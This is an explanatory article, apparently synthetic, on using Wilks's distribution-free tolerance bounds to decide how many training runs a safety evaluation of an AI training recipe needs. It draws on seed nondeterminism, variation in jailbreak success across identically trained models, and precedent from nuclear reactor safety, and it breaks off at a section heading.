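# How many training seeds a safety evaluation needs: Wilks's distribution-free tolerance bounds applied to repeated training runs

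## What would it mean to certify a training recipe?

Developers judge the safety of an AI model by testing it and recording a score, such as the share of harmful requests it complies with. Training is partly random, so training again on the same data with the same settings produces a slightly different model and sometimes a very different score. A developer can't tell from one model how much the scores vary. The developer could train many models and take the worst score as an upper limit, but would need to know how many are enough. The American statistician Samuel Wilks answered the general form of that question in 1941. He worked out how large a sample must be for its most extreme value to serve as a limit for a stated share of the population it was drawn from, whatever the shape of the distribution. Nuclear engineers later applied his result to slow computer simulations of reactor accidents.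 The best-known case requires 59 runs, and some researchers have begun to count training runs the same way.

### Runs, seeds and recipes

A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. Training starts from random weights, or from those of an existing base model, and adjusts them using a small batch of examples at a time. A run is one complete execution of this process and yields one model. The seed is the number that initializes the run's random number generator. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) defines a recipe as everything that determines the outcome of training except chance: the base model, the data, the procedure and its settings, the software, and a policy on what may vary between runs. By this definition, a finished model is one sample from a recipe, and the same procedure applied to new data is a new recipe.

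Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list what can differ between two training runs: the initial weights, the order of the examples, random changes to the examples (such as flipping an image), dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), and the low-level arithmetic of the graphics processor. A seed controls all of these except the arithmetic. As *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains, the result of computer addition depends on the order of the terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0, while subtracting it first leaves 1. A processor that adds thousands of numbers in parallel does not always combine them in the same order, because a fixed order is slower.

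Summers and Dinneen found that training amplifies such rounding differences. They trained a small image classifier twice with every source of randomness held constant, but in the second run they changed one weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, from -0.0066514308 to -0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, the two networks differed in accuracy by more than ten percentage points, though both ended near 90%. They then varied one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points when only the initial weights varied, 0.22 when only the processor's arithmetic did, and 0.26 when everything varied at once, so removing one source hardly narrows the spread. Pairs of these models had nearly equal accuracy but still disagreed on about one test image in ten. For an evaluator concerned with particular bad answers,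 that disagreement should be more worrying than the spread in accuracy.

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) reports that tiny disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that the effect fades quickly as training goes on. Summers and Dinneen saw it fade only slowly. The first paper mainly measures distances between networks and the second mainly measures the spread of accuracy, so their findings may not conflict.

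The same thing happens in language models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pretraining (the long first stage, on general text) of a released one-billion-parameter model twice from its original seed. They gave all the models the same safety training and compared which jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, succeeded on each. Prompt-by-prompt success rates correlated at 0.985 for models that shared one pretraining run and at 0.814 for models from different pretraining seeds. The repeats from the same seed correlated at 0.844, much closer to the result for different seeds than to the result for a shared run.

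So a seed does not identify a model, at least after a long run. Short fine-tuning jobs, which adapt an existing model to a narrower task, may be more repeatable. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Create fine-tuning job*, the same seed and settings should give the same result but "may differ in rare cases". *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that careful settings can make training repeatable on one platform and software release, but generally not across them. Repeatability matters less for certification than it seems to, because a perfect copy of the run with seed 42 provides no information about the run with seed 43. A count of "seeds" should therefore be read as a count of fresh runs.

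How much a recipe's results vary by chance depends on which stages of training the recipe includes. Chang and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often jailbreaks succeeded against their safety-trained models, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the seed of the later safety training for 19%. If a recipe starts from one fixed base model, only the safety-training seed can vary, but if it includes pretraining, the pretraining run can vary too.

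### Scores, limits and quantiles

Here a higher score is worse, as with an error rate. Choi and colleagues publish all 59 scores for one of their recipes, which fine-tunes BERT-base, a small and fairly old language model, to detect made-up answers to questions. Only the seed changed between runs. Converted from accuracy to error rate, most scores are near 3%, but the five worst are 8.0%, 9.8%, 10.2%, 14.0% and 20.2%.

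A limit turns scores into passes and failures. With a limit of 10%, three of the 59 runs fail. With a limit of 30%, which is the one Choi and colleagues set, none does. The developer has to fix the limit before the first run, since otherwise it could slide to just above whatever the worst score turned out to be. Write S for the score of a new run and L for the limit. The failure probability is then

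p = Pr(S > L).

The observed share, 3 out of 59 or about 5%, is an estimate of p. The true value depends on the distribution of scores over all the runs the recipe could produce, and the 59 runs are a sample from that distribution.

The 95% quantile is the smallest score that at least 95% of all possible runs do not exceed. It is no higher than the limit exactly when p is at most 5%. The 95% quantile of the 59 observed scores is 10.2%, but the quantile across all possible runs could be lower or higher.

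Suppose the developer now announces the worst observed score, 20.2%, as an upper bound for the recipe. The content of that bound is the share of all possible runs that it covers. It might be 99.9% or it might be 93%, and the developer cannot see which. A second developer with 59 fresh runs would get a different worst score, with a different content. Confidence is the share of such repeated experiments in which the content reaches the level the developer states. If U is the bound and F(U) the share of all runs at or below it, then a bound with 95% content at 95% confidence, 95/95 for short, satisfies

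Pr(F(U) ≥ 0.95) ≥ 0.95.

The outer probability is over the random sample of training runs, and the inner 0.95 refers to future runs. Statisticians call a value with this property a tolerance bound.

### This model, or models like it

The claim that a model is safe enough needs different evidence from the claim that models made by its training recipe rarely fail. The first claim calls for testing the model itself, as companies that fine-tune models for customers have done. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to a service that the company is winding down, OpenAI tests every fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories, each with its own pass threshold, and blocks a model that fails too many examples in any of them. Microsoft also tests each fine-tuned model for harmful responses before it becomes available for deployment. These checks need no theory of repeated runs, because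 a model's safety doesn't depend on whether other models made by the same recipe fail.

Checking one trained model gives little information about the recipe, because a recipe that produces an unsafe model in one run out of five would still pass a single check 80% of the time.

The second claim is mostly unnecessary where the test is cheap and reliable, because the developer can test each model, discard the failures and train again. Choi and colleagues point out that this takes 1/(1 − p) runs on average for each model that passes, or 1.25 runs at a failure rate of p = 0.2. The failure rate then matters only for the cost of training. It becomes a safety concern when individual models are not tested, are tested too late, or have problems the test misses.

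Automatic retraining is the clearest case. A pipeline that trains a new version whenever fresh data arrive may put versions into use without checking each one against a limit. Even when someone does check, it can be useful to know in advance how often versions will fail. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to an AI medical device, including retraining, before the new versions exist. Its guidance on such plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Choi and colleagues, the plan sets acceptance criteria, and the guidance recommends that manufacturers record any version that misses them and keep it out of use. This covers what to do with a failed version, but not how often to expect one.

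Customers of a fine-tuning service are often in a weaker position, because they may have no test data separate from the training data they hand over. A hallucination detector from a collapsed run may flag nothing, which to the customer looks the same as a system with no hallucinations. The service owns the computers and the logs, so it could run the recipe several times and report how often runs collapse.

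A claim about the recipe would also be valuable to a developer who has to choose a training method before paying for the run, but this is where it is hardest to get. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that pretrained ten models of seven billion parameters, each taking about 15,000 hours on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. Fifty-nine such runs would take about 885,000 hours. In practice the evidence would have to come from smaller models, whose training counts as a different recipe.

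Some properties take a lot of work to measure on every model. The jailbreak comparison by Chang and colleagues took 20 responses to each of 3,212 prompts, or about 64,000 responses per model. A developer might run such a test on a sample of runs and then rely on the result for later models from the same recipe. This can help when the test takes too much work to repeat on every model, or when customers can't run it themselves. But some test must be able to detect the property, because otherwise the sample runs would have no scores.

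When a test is imperfect, how strongly a pass supports the claim that a model is good also depends on how often its recipe fails. Suppose a test catches nine out of ten bad models and never rejects a good one. If the recipe fails 20% of the time, 2.4% of the models that pass are bad. If it fails 1% of the time, only 0.1% are.

### Why a sample cannot certify the maximum

No finite number of runs can establish the highest score a recipe could ever produce, which is what people who ask about worst-case safety usually want to know. Suppose two recipes behave identically, except that one run in a million of the second produces a catastrophically bad model. The chance that 59 runs of the second recipe contain no such model is (1 − 0.000001)^59, or about 99.994%. In those cases, the scores look just as they would under the first recipe. Any rule that uses only the scores and certifies a maximum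 for the first recipe will therefore almost always wrongly certify the same maximum for the second.

More runs make it possible to rule out rarer failures, but never all of them. A million runs of the second recipe would still miss the catastrophe 37% of the time, and a million clean runs would be compatible with a failure that happens once in a billion. The observed scores also don't limit how bad an unseen score could be. Some scores have a maximum by definition, such as an error rate, which cannot exceed 100%, but that limit holds for every recipe and needs no runs. Assumptions about the shape of the distribution can support stronger conclusions from the same data, but the guarantee then depends on those assumptions.

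A sample of runs can support only a weaker claim, one that bounds a quantile instead of the maximum. Choi and colleagues say the developer must openly choose how much failure the claim allows and how much uncertainty to accept about that. The first choice sets the bound's content, the share of runs it has to cover, and the second sets the confidence. At 95/95, the developer accepts that up to one run in twenty may exceed the bound, by any amount. For a service that trains 10,000 models a year, this could mean 500 of them. Lowering the allowance to one run in a million, still at 95% confidence, would take about three million runs without a failure.

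### The older question about seeds

Machine learning already has a literature on how many seeds to use, and its numbers are much smaller. It began in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups differed significantly on a standard test (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms. They declined to recommend a fixed number of runs and suggested power analysis, which computes the sample size needed to detect a difference of a given size.

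In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) also compared an algorithm with itself, using five seeds on each side, and one side appeared to perform better (p = 0.031). In another example, two variants differed by 1,382 points of average reward, a difference that a test would miss 51% of the time with five seeds per variant and 19% of the time with ten. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives similar advice. It recommends running a pilot of perhaps ten seeds to estimate the spread, then calculating how many seeds are needed to detect the smallest improvement that matters.

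This is good advice for deciding which of two methods is better on average, and researchers still need it. Chang and colleagues found that comparing two pretraining datasets by training one model on each ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. But even a precise estimate of the average doesn't show how often runs fail. Suppose one recipe produces runs with a 2% error rate 99% of the time and a 60% error rate the other 1%, while a rival's runs always have an error rate of 4%. The first recipe has the better average, 2.58%, but if the limit is 10%, only the first ever fails. A comparison with ten seeds each will usually favor the first recipe, and about 90% of the time its ten runs will include no failures.

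## How does Wilks's bound turn a number of runs into a guarantee?

The chance that a sample of runs misses a rare failure is the product of each run's chance of avoiding it. Wilks's bound applies the same calculation to a different event, a score above the recipe's 95% quantile. By definition, 5% of runs score above it, so the developer can calculate the chance that a sample includes no such run without knowing the quantile's value.

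### The largest of n scores

Write q for the content the developer wants, such as 0.95, and Q for the q-quantile of the recipe's scores. Suppose for the moment that scores vary continuously, so that two runs never tie. The argument then takes four steps:

1. One run scores below Q with probability q, because that is what makes Q the q-quantile.
2. If the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, all n of them score below Q with probability q^n.
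3. Otherwise at least one run scores Q or more. The maximum then does too, and at least a share q of all possible runs lies at or below it.
4. The maximum therefore covers a share q of runs with confidence 1 − q^n.

All the assumptions are used in step 2. Multiplying the probabilities requires the runs to be independent, and using the same q for every run requires their scores to have the same distribution.

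For 95% content, the confidence is 5% after one run, 40% after ten and 90% after 45. To find the number of runs for a chosen confidence C, the developer sets 1 − q^n ≥ C and takes logarithms. Dividing by ln(q), which is negative, reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(q).

At 95/95 the right-hand side is ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) = −2.9957/−0.0513, or about 58.4. The number of runs must be a whole number at least this large, so the answer is 59. With 58 runs the confidence is 94.9%, and with 59 it is 95.2%. Pál and Makai (2002) round down to 58 in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* and note that engineers use 59. Several of their other sample sizes are one too low for the same reason.

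The National Research Council's *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) gives the same formula for manufacturers who must show that most of their units meet a specification but can't test every unit. In its worked example, the largest of 15 measurements is 1.64, which is an upper bound for 95% of units with only 54% confidence. Reaching 90% confidence would take 45 units. If the measurements are assumed to follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 15 are enough for 90% confidence, and the bound is their average plus about 2.07 standard deviations, or 2.26. That is far above the largest measurement, and it is only as reliable as the assumption. For training runs the assumption can be badly wrong, as the handful of very high error rates among the 59 BERT runs shows.

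Where a higher score is better, the same argument works from the other end of the scale, with the minimum as a lower bound.

### Why the shape of the distribution drops out

None of the four steps uses the shape of the distribution. The reason is easier to see if we replace each score with its rank among all the runs the recipe could produce. A run that scores at least as high as 80% of possible runs gets the value 0.8. In symbols, the score S becomes F(S), where F is the cumulative distribution function, the share of possible runs at or below a given score.

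For continuous scores, the new values F(S) are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever F looks like. The lowest 30% of runs always make up 30% of runs, so Pr(F(S) ≤ 0.3) = 0.3, and the same holds for any other fraction. Nobody can calculate these values, since F is unknown, but the replacement keeps the runs in the same order. The run with the worst score therefore has the highest F(S), which is the content of the maximum. So for every recipe, this content behaves like the largest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The probability that all n numbers fall below q is q^n.

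For the same reason, the choice of scale doesn't matter. If a developer reports the logarithm of the error rate instead of the error rate, the same run is still the worst, and its score still covers the same share of runs.

The largest value can vary widely between samples, but Wilks's formula predicts how often it will exceed a given quantile. Pál and Makai drew 1,000 samples of 58 values each from a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. The largest value in a sample ranged from 22.6 to 132.3. It exceeded the true 95% quantile, 27.7, in 949 of the 1,000 samples, matching the formula's prediction.

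Statisticians call such a bound distribution-free. *Distribution-Free Statistical Intervals*, a handbook chapter, distinguishes this from the looser term "nonparametric". A nonparametric method constructs the bound without assuming a shape for the distribution, but how often the bound succeeds may still depend on that shape. Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó (2026) give a recent example in *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals*, where they calibrate the method by repeatedly resampling the data. In their simulations it often gave tighter limits than Wilks's method while keeping reliable coverage. That is encouraging, but the evidence covers only the distributions they simulated, whereas 1 − q^n is proven for all continuous distributions.

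### Using the second-largest score, or a lower one

A single odd run can set the maximum, so a developer may prefer a bound that does not depend on one run. The second-largest score can also serve as a bound, as can the third-largest and so on, but each step down the list requires more runs for the same guarantee.

The largest score reaches Q if at least one run does. The rth-largest reaches Q if at least r runs do. Each run lands above Q with probability 1 − q, so the number that do so follows the binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The bound fails when that number is r − 1 or less. The confidence is therefore

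1 − Σ C(n, j) (1 − q)^j q^(n−j), summed over j = 0, 1, …, r − 1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. For r = 1 only the term q^n remains in the sum, which is the earlier result. For r = 2 the confidence is 1 − q^n − n(1 − q)q^(n−1).

Discarding the worst run as an outlier lowers the confidence, which the second formula gives. With 59 runs and 95% content, it falls from 95.2% to 80.1%. If the developer of the BERT recipe announced the second-worst error rate, 14.0%, instead of the worst, 20.2%, one such announcement in five could be wrong. Discarding the worst run and still having 95% confidence takes 93 runs.

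There is another way to derive the same result, which gives the whole distribution of the content and not only its chance of reaching q. Take the n uniform values F(S) and ask how the rth-largest can fall in a narrow interval around some number u. One value has to lie in the interval, n − r below it and r − 1 above it. Counting the ways to assign the runs to these places gives the density

n! / ((n − r)! (r − 1)!) × u^(n−r) (1 − u)^(r−1).

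This is the Beta distribution with parameters n − r + 1 and r. The confidence is the area under its density from q to 1, and integrating by parts turns that area into the binomial sum. *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (Murphy, 1948) plots the solutions for samples of up to 500. The statistics program Minitab still computes its exact nonparametric limits from the Beta distribution, according to its *Methods and formulas for the tolerance intervals in Tolerance Intervals (Nonnormal Distribution)*.

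The numbers of runs for the first five orders appear in Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, a study at Idaho National Laboratory, a US center for reactor research:

| Order | Score that serves as the bound | Runs above the limit that still allow a pass | Runs for 95/95 | Runs for 99% content at 95% confidence |
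|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | largest | 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 2 | second-largest | 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 3 | third-largest | 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 4 | fourth-largest | 3 | 153 | 773 |
| 5 | fifth-largest | 4 | 181 | 913 |

Each additional order requires fewer extra runs than the one before, from 34 for the second order to 28 for the fifth. Hallee and Metzroth recommended the fourth order for their laboratory's code because higher orders overshoot the true quantile by less.

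The developer has to choose the order before seeing any scores. If someone looks at 59 results and then decides whether to count the worst one, neither the first-order nor the second-order confidence level applies. A higher order does not guarantee a lower bound. Pál and Makai point out that the second-largest score in the larger sample may be higher than the largest score in the smaller one.

For the first-order bound, the required number of runs depends on content and confidence as follows:

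| Content | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |

Raising the content takes many more runs than raising the confidence. Starting from 95/95, going to 99% confidence takes about half as many runs again, while going to 99% content takes five times as many. When q is close to 1, ln(q) is close to −(1 − q), so at 95% confidence the number of runs is roughly 3/(1 − q). Halving the share of runs that may exceed the bound therefore roughly doubles the number of runs needed. At 95% content, halving the chance that the bound is wrong adds about 14 runs each time.

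### What a handful of runs can support

Few developers can train a large model 59 times. The formula also works backwards: given n runs and a confidence C, the content that the maximum covers is

q = (1 − C)^(1/n).

At 95% confidence this is 0.05^(1/n). The last column of the following table instead fixes the content at 95% and gives the confidence.

| Runs | Content of the maximum at 95% confidence | Confidence that the maximum covers 95% of runs |
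|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 5 | 55% | 23% |
| 10 | 74% | 40% |
| 25 | 89% | 72% |
| 59 | 95% | 95% |

So a developer who trains three models and reports the worst score as an upper limit can claim, with 95% confidence, that the limit holds for at least 37% of runs. The other 63% might exceed it. With five runs, the group size in the reinforcement learning comparisons described earlier, that share rises to slightly more than half.

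The worst of three scores usually covers more runs than the bound guarantees, because the guarantee has to hold in 95% of repeated experiments, including ones in which all three runs happen to be good. At 50% confidence, the maximum of three runs covers 79% of runs and the maximum of ten covers 93%. Ten runs may therefore be useful to a developer who wants a reasonable guess about the recipe, but they guarantee much less to one who wants to be wrong no more than one time in twenty.

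The early runs raise the guaranteed content the most. Going from three runs to ten doubles it, from 37% to 74%, while going from 25 to 59 adds only six percentage points. But those six points can matter more for safety than the earlier gain, because the share of runs that may exceed the bound falls by more than half, from 11% to 5%.

### The same test as counting failures

Suppose the developer fixes a limit L in advance, trains 59 models and accepts the recipe if the worst score is no higher than L. Another developer only counts how many scores exceed L and accepts the recipe if none does. For the same 59 scores, they will always reach the same decision, because the highest score is at or below L exactly when no score is above it.

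The guarantees agree as well. The usual way to bound a failure probability p from a count is the method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It takes as its upper bound the value of p at which a count this low or lower would have only a 5% chance. With no failures in n runs, that chance is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 1 minus the content in the previous table. For 59 runs the bound is 4.95%, just under the 5% that 95/95 allows. For ten runs it is 26%. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, describes such one-sided bounds as exact in the sense that their lowest chance of covering the true value equals the stated confidence.

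The match extends to every order. The second-largest score is at or below the limit when at most one run fails, the third-largest when at most two fail, and so on. Pál and Makai calculated the Clopper-Pearson bounds for 100 runs, using a procedure they call a sign test. With 95% confidence, at least 97.0% of runs stay within the limit if none of the 100 fails, 95.3% if one fails and 93.8% if two fail. So 100 runs can satisfy 95/95 with one failure but not with two. The table of orders gives the same answer, since allowing one failure requires 93 runs and allowing two requires 124.

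The exact calculation is safer than the standard normal approximation, which Pál and Makai also give for samples larger than 50. For 100 runs with no failures, the approximation gives a lower bound on the pass rate of 97.4% at 95% confidence, where the exact bound is 97.0%. Even an error this small can affect when testing stops. A developer who relied on the approximation at 95/95 would stop after 52 clean runs, with a true confidence of 93.1%.

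An older Bayesian method in the same paper assumes that all failure probabilities are equally likely before the first run. After n clean runs, the probability that p is at most 5% is then 1 − 0.95^(n+1). The exponent is one higher than in Wilks's formula, so this method needs one fewer clean run, 58 instead of 59.

Although the two tests always agree, one reason to report the maximum is that it shows the margin. A recipe whose worst error rate in 59 runs is 4% and a recipe whose worst is 29% both have zero failures against a limit of 30%, so counting failures gives both the same bound of 4.95% on the share of runs that fail. The maximum supports a much stronger statement about the first recipe. The researchers who trained the BERT models had set their limit at 30%, but the same 59 runs support a 95/95 bound of 20.2% on the error rate.

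The maximum is also useful to people whose limits the developer doesn't know. If it covers 95% of runs, then the failure probability is at most 5% for every limit at or above it. One customer may accept an error rate of 25% and another only 10%, and both can compare their own limit with the same published maximum. They need no correction for multiple comparisons, because every comparison is right whenever the bound is right. For the developer's own test, the limit must still be fixed before the first run. If the developer instead sets it at the observed maximum afterwards, the tolerance bound is still valid, but every recipe would pass the test.

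When some runs fail, counting the failures is more informative than reporting the maximum. With a limit of 10%, three of the 59 BERT runs fail, and the maximum shows only that the recipe missed the target. The Clopper-Pearson bound for three failures in 59 is 12.6%, so the developer can still say with 95% confidence that no more than about one run in eight exceeds the limit. That may be good enough for a recipe that takes little compute and whose models are all tested before use. Publishing all the scores lets readers do either calculation.

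### Ties and coarse scores

The derivation assumed that no two runs get the same score, but safety scores often tie. An error rate on 500 prompts can take only 501 values, and several good models may get every prompt right.

Ties affect step 1. When many runs share the score Q, the chance of scoring strictly below Q can be less than q. Suppose that 90% of a recipe's runs fail no safety checks and 10% fail exactly one, so the 95% quantile is one failed check. The worst of 59 runs falls below that quantile only if all 59 fail no checks, which has a probability of 0.9^59, or 0.2%. The confidence is therefore 99.8%, above the 95.2% that the formula gives. If 96% of runs failed no checks, the 95% quantile would be zero, and any single run would reach it.

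Ties never lower the confidence below the formula's value. Suppose each run also gets a random number, used only to break ties. The ranking then has no ties, so the formula is exact, and the top-ranked run covers a share q of runs with confidence 1 − q^n. Without the tie-breakers, runs that ranked above the maximum only because of their random number share its score, so the maximum covers them too. The share it covers therefore cannot shrink, and the confidence is at least 1 − q^n. The same reasoning applies to the second-largest score and all the others.

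Wilks's original result had stricter conditions than later versions. In *Non-Parametric Estimation. I. Validation of Order Statistics*, Scheffe and Tukey (1945) reported that earlier work had assumed the population has a continuous density, meaning a smooth curve of relative frequencies. They showed that a cumulative distribution without jumps is enough, and then modified the limits to hold for any distribution.

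When runs can tie, Wilks's bound covers runs that score at or below the observed maximum, not just those below it. If every run of a recipe scores exactly 0, for example, the maximum is 0 and no run scores below it. A maximum equal to the limit is therefore acceptable if only scores above the limit fail. If a score equal to the limit also counts as a failure, the developer has to require a maximum strictly below the limit.

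Ties don't matter when the limit is fixed in advance. Each run either exceeds the limit or doesn't, so the number of failures is binomial however coarse the scores are.

### From machine parts to computer codes

Wilks was working on a problem from Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had asked for ways to make guarantees about mass-produced lots of parts, as the statistician Frederick Mosteller recounts in the encyclopedia article *Wilks, S. S.* A part can be too large or too small, so limits on both sides were a natural goal. In Mosteller's example, the range from the smallest to the largest of ten measurements covers at least 80% of the population with probability 0.62.

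That is the same figure as for the second-largest of ten used as an upper bound: 1 − 0.8^10 − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8^9 = 0.62. The American statistician John Tukey explained why in *Non-Parametric Estimation II. Statistically Equivalent Blocks and Tolerance Regions* (1947). A sample of n divides the range of the population into n + 1 blocks: one below the smallest value, one above the largest, and the rest between neighboring values. Each block holds a random share of the population, 1/(n + 1) on average. No block tends to be larger than another, so the confidence depends only on how many blocks the limits leave out. Using the maximum as an upper bound leaves out one block, so 95/95 requires 59 runs. Using the second-largest value leaves out the top two, and a range from smallest to largest leaves out one at each end, so both require 93.

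Wilks published his original paper, *Determination of sample sizes for setting tolerance limits*, in 1941. His 1942 sequel treated the subject as a problem of using a first sample to predict a second. Both papers are listed in *Order statistics*, his 1948 survey of the field. In 1943 Abraham Wald extended the method to several measurements on each item.

Wald's idea carries over to models with more than one safety score. Suppose each run has one score for harmful compliance and another for refusing harmless requests. The developer takes the highest harmful-compliance score as the first limit and sets that run aside. The highest refusal score among the remaining runs becomes the second limit. This leaves out two blocks, so 93 runs are enough to claim at 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs fall within both limits. The developer has to decide beforehand which score to cut first. Fraser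 (1951), in *Sequentially Determined Statistically Equivalent Blocks*, later relaxed this kind of restriction by letting the rule for each cut depend on the blocks already removed.

In *On distribution-free tolerance limits in random sampling* (1944), Herbert Robbins proved that, among limits that vary continuously with the data, only order statistics (the sample values ranked by size) have a content whose distribution is the same for every continuous population. Adding a margin of one percentage point to the maximum, for example, covers few additional runs if a recipe's error rates range from 0 to 90%, but covers every run if they all lie within half a point of each other. The confidence then depends on the distribution, which the developer doesn't know. The padded maximum is still a valid bound, since it is never lower than the maximum, but no single number describes how much safer the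 padding makes it.

The German nuclear safety institute GRS brought Wilks's formula into nuclear engineering in the early 1990s (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2018, *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*). Accident simulation codes are deterministic, so engineers draw the uncertain inputs at random, run the code and record an output such as a peak temperature. Pál and Makai treat the code as a black box, because the formula uses only the outputs. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many inputs vary or how they interact, so an engineer who varies 50 quantities needs the same 59 runs as one who varies five. The same holds for training, where one seed can change millions of initial weights. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, an article from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity in the nuclear industry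 to its simplicity and how well it fits established regulation.

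## What does the guarantee promise, and how has it been misread?

A developer who has trained several models and recorded the worst score may only want to know whether the next model will score worse. Answering that question takes far fewer runs than answering Wilks's, which is about all later runs of the recipe together.

### The next run and all later runs

Suppose a developer trains n models and then one more. If the runs differ only by chance and no two scores tie, each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to be the worst, so the last one is the worst with probability 1/(n + 1). After 19 runs, that probability is 1/20. The worst of the 19 scores is therefore a 95% prediction bound, meaning that the next run's score has a 95% probability of falling below it. A 95/95 tolerance bound, which gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of future runs would score below it, takes 59 runs.

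The prediction bound needs fewer runs because its 95% is an average over both the 19 runs and the next one. The maximum of 19 runs covers 95% of future runs on average, but it covers at least 95% in only 62% of experiments, and less than 90% in 14%. If 1,000 developers each make 19 runs of their own recipe and then train one more model, about 50 will see that model exceed their bound. If each goes on to train thousands of models, about 5% of all those models will exceed their developer's bound, but the rate will vary between developers. For about 135 developers, more than 10% of their models will exceed the bound, and they can't tell this from their 19 scores. If each had made 59 runs, only about two would be in that position.

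A customer who orders a single fine-tuned model cares about one run, so a prediction bound is enough. A developer who certifies a recipe once and then retrains every week needs a tolerance bound, because an unlucky sample would make the bound too low for every later model.

Some decisions concern a fixed number of future runs. Among n earlier runs and m later ones, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the probability that no later run exceeds the earlier maximum is n/(n + m). After 59 runs, that probability is 98.3% for the next run, about 86% for the next ten and 50% for the next 59. A developer who wants 95% assurance that none of the next ten models exceeds the earlier maximum needs 190 runs beforehand.

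Conformal prediction, a popular way to attach error guarantees to a trained model's outputs, uses the same ranking argument. The user measures how badly each of n held-out examples fits the model and takes one of the highest values as a cutoff, so that a new example exceeds it with probability at most a chosen ε. This guarantee, too, is an average over possible held-out sets, and applications often give no stronger one. For example, *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) starts from such an average guarantee for each step of an AI agent that classifies network attacks.

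Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that the method also gives a guarantee about the particular held-out set in hand, called training-conditional validity. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new examples is at most E, provided that

δ ≥ Pr(B ≤ ε(n + 1) − 1),

where B is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability E, and the right-hand side of the inequality inside the brackets is rounded down. If the cutoff is the maximum, then ε = 1/(n + 1) and the condition becomes (1 − E)^n ≤ δ. Setting E and δ to 0.05 gives 59 again. Vovk describes the method as a conditional version of Wilks's. The same paper has a simpler formula, E ≥ ε + √(−ln δ / 2n), but for 59 runs it guarantees a content of only 82%, so small samples need the exact version.

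The average guarantee needs fewer runs than the tolerance bound, and it only requires them to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change any probabilities. The tolerance bound requires them to be independent. Runs that share a base model may be exchangeable but not independent.

### How 95/95 became routine in reactor safety

When a pipe breaks and a reactor loses coolant, the fuel heats up. Regulators limit how hot the metal cladding around the fuel may get, and engineers simulate the accident to show that the temperature stays below the limit. Mendizábal Sanz (2024), in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, describes the usual procedure. Engineers choose the uncertain inputs that matter most, give each a probability distribution, and draw new values from those distributions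 for every run. US rules require the analyst to look for the worst size and location of the break, so engineers fix those two inputs at the most severe values they find and sample the rest.

The US rule for these accidents dates from 1974 and at first required deliberately pessimistic models, which gave a single temperature to compare with the limit. A revision in the late 1980s also allowed realistic models, provided the analysis showed "with a high level of probability" that the limits would hold. Official guidance from 1989 put that probability at 95% but set no confidence level to account for the limited number of runs. The German institute GRS used 95% confidence when it applied Wilks's formula, and regulators began to require explicit values for both numbers once the method had spread. The 95% confidence level is thus a convention that came with the method. It wasn't derived from how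 safe a reactor needs to be, and there is no special reason to use it for AI models.

The method appealed to regulators because it is simple, exact and almost free of assumptions. Mendizábal Sanz also argues that regulators should keep content and confidence separate instead of merging them into one probability. This means preferring a tolerance bound to a prediction bound, because a tolerance bound is generally stricter at the same nominal level. The book also counts the method's wide scatter as an advantage for the regulator, since the scatter tends to push results toward the limit.

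Because of this scatter, an analyst whose sample fails could be tempted to quietly draw another. Mendizábal Sanz warns that this would invalidate the analysis. The book recommends that the regulator either impose the seed of the random number generator or check that the analyst did not control it. Developers could redraw training runs in the same way. If each run of a recipe has a 5% chance of failing, the recipe passes a 59-run test that allows no failures about 5% of the time. If the developer may repeat the test up to ten times and reports only a success, the recipe gets a pass about 39% of the time.

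### How well the bound performs

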